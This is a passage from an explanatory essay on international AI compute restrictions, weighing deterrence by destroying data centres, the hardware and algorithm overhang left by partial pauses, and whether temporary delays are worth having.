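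Those times are very uncertain. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a tenfold cut in compute slowed progress by a factor of 3.5 to 8. If the same range applies to increases, 100 times more compute would produce a year's progress in six days to a month. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also objected that some work has to happen in sequence. If researchers must wait a week for the result of one test before designing the next, more chips cannot shorten the wait. Making a year's progress in a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay. But even a month would leave governments little time to react.

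New algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies could study them but might not be allowed to use them. A country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately, on far more chips than it had when the deal began. As more countries and companies acquired enough chips and algorithms, more of them could start an intelligence explosion. Each would have a stronger reason to act first if it expected a rival to cheat.

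Plan A would deter cheating with the threat of destroying chips. America would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada, within easy reach of America. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep working. If one country cheated, the other could withhold permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

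Forethought doubts that this would work. A few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long, and the country that cheated might already have copied its best models elsewhere. The rival would also have to carry out the threat despite the enormous harm to itself. If China destroyed American data centres, America would destroy China's, and both would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and much of each other's AI-run industry to prevent a quick recovery.

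China would also have a strategic reason to hesitate. By 2040 America would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. But each country would keep a reserve roughly in proportion to its share before the deal, when America had 80% and China 8%. Destroying everything outside the reserves would therefore leave America with about ten times as much compute as China, up from less than twice as much. If neither side carried out the threat, China would enter the race much stronger than it is today.

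How much this matters depends on the likely outcome without a deal. Forethought argues that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is already almost certain to be fatal, making it faster adds little danger. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new risk. The economic evidence described earlier does not settle which case is more likely.

Forethought leans towards the opposite partial restriction, at least at first. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If software progress proved dangerous, they could later allow more chips and rely on hardware instead. Switching the other way would mean destroying valuable data centres and factories. The main disadvantages are less readable AI and a greater risk of leaks to secret projects, which developers could reduce by favouring methods that work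 only at large scale.

This alternative may be more acceptable to Plan A's supporters than it first appears. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter proposed a similar version, "Plan A*", and guessed that heavy restrictions on compute would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That is much longer than the one to nine years gained by a freeze on compute in the forecasting models. Another participant considered Plan A* one of about five plans that could compete with the original.

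### What accumulates during a partial pause

Forethought's objection is an example of the overhang problem, which applies to most partial restrictions. Suppose that without any limits, training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each triple every year, so effective compute would grow ninefold a year. Governments impose a restriction for two years and then end it suddenly. To keep the example simple, assume that each input grows independently of the other, and count today's effective compute as 1:

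| What is stopped for two years | Effective compute at the end | Unused stock | Effective compute soon after the restriction ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | None | 81 | None |
| Larger training runs | 9 | Nine times as many chips | 81 | Almost none |
| New chips | 9 | None | 9 | One year |
| Research on methods | 9 | None | 9 | One year |
| Use of new methods, but not research | 9 | Methods nine times as efficient | 81 | Almost none |
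| Training growth, new chips and research | 1 | None | 1 | Two years |

Effective compute reaches only 9 in each of the partial cases, so they look identical while the restriction lasts, but they differ afterwards. If governments limit only training runs, companies can keep buying chips and use them all in one large run as soon as the limit ends. If governments instead stop the supply of new chips, companies use better methods as they find them, and no stock of idle chips builds up.

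In practice, a freeze on chips would also slow the search for methods, so the lasting delay could exceed a year. It could also be shorter, because companies might save money, prepare buildings and reserve electricity during the freeze, then install chips unusually quickly afterwards. They would also have had two years' practice at getting more out of scarce compute.

After a ban on research alone, researchers would have nine times as much compute for experiments as before, and the discoveries they missed during the ban would still be left to make. Under the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much experiment compute affects the pace of research, work would restart at about 2.4 times its old rate, and developers would recover part of the lost year.

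A ban on training runs might also leave fewer idle chips than the table suggests. Companies pay for chips partly with revenue from better models, and investors might spend less if nobody could train larger ones. But companies also need chips to serve customers, and Plan A would deliberately keep the stock growing. The overhang therefore depends on whether a restriction reduces investment or only stops companies from using the chips they buy.

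The MIRI draft would fully halt training and research, but it too would leave some overhang, since the remaining hardware could be used if the rules failed. Existing chips could keep running and chip production could continue, although the council could limit yearly production. Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and closing factories, which might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided that monitoring could instead preserve the benefits of existing AI at an acceptable risk.

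### Whether a temporary delay is worth having

In the example, effective compute is never higher with a temporary restriction than without one. A ban on larger runs delays a capability that needs an effective compute of 30 by about five months, even though developers catch up completely when the ban ends. It does not delay a capability that needs more than 81. An overhang can therefore cancel the delay for later capabilities without making any of them arrive early.

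If a training ban freed chips for research, developers might still get further than they would have without the ban, but the effect would probably be small. If final training runs use a tenth of a company's research compute, moving that tenth to experiments would increase experiment compute by only about 11%.

The stronger argument that pauses backfire is that capabilities could arrive more suddenly after they end. Without a ban, effective compute would take a year to rise from 9 to 81, and developers could study several models along the way. After a ban, a company might make the same jump in one training run. In the 2023 debate about pausing, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make sudden jumps more likely, force safety researchers to work with weaker models, and drive development underground or to countries with looser rules.

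Her argument depends heavily on how safety research makes progress. If researchers learn mainly by testing increasingly capable models, a pause deprives them of those models and may then leave them facing a much stronger one all at once. If existing models still pose enough unsolved problems to keep researchers busy, two more years with them are valuable. The security repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies can use a pause productively, but repairing security is easier than making a superintelligence safe.

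The effect of a pause depends just as much on who takes part. If other countries continue at full speed, a pause may let less careful developers take the lead, and the paused companies will have a reason to catch up quickly. If every advanced developer stops, the main danger is a jump when the pause ends. Governments could reduce this danger by lifting a cap in steps, for example by letting the largest permitted training run triple every six months. Developers and regulators could then test each new model before anyone trained a larger one. But the idle chips would remain available throughout, so this would work only if inspectors could still detect a company or country that skipped a step.
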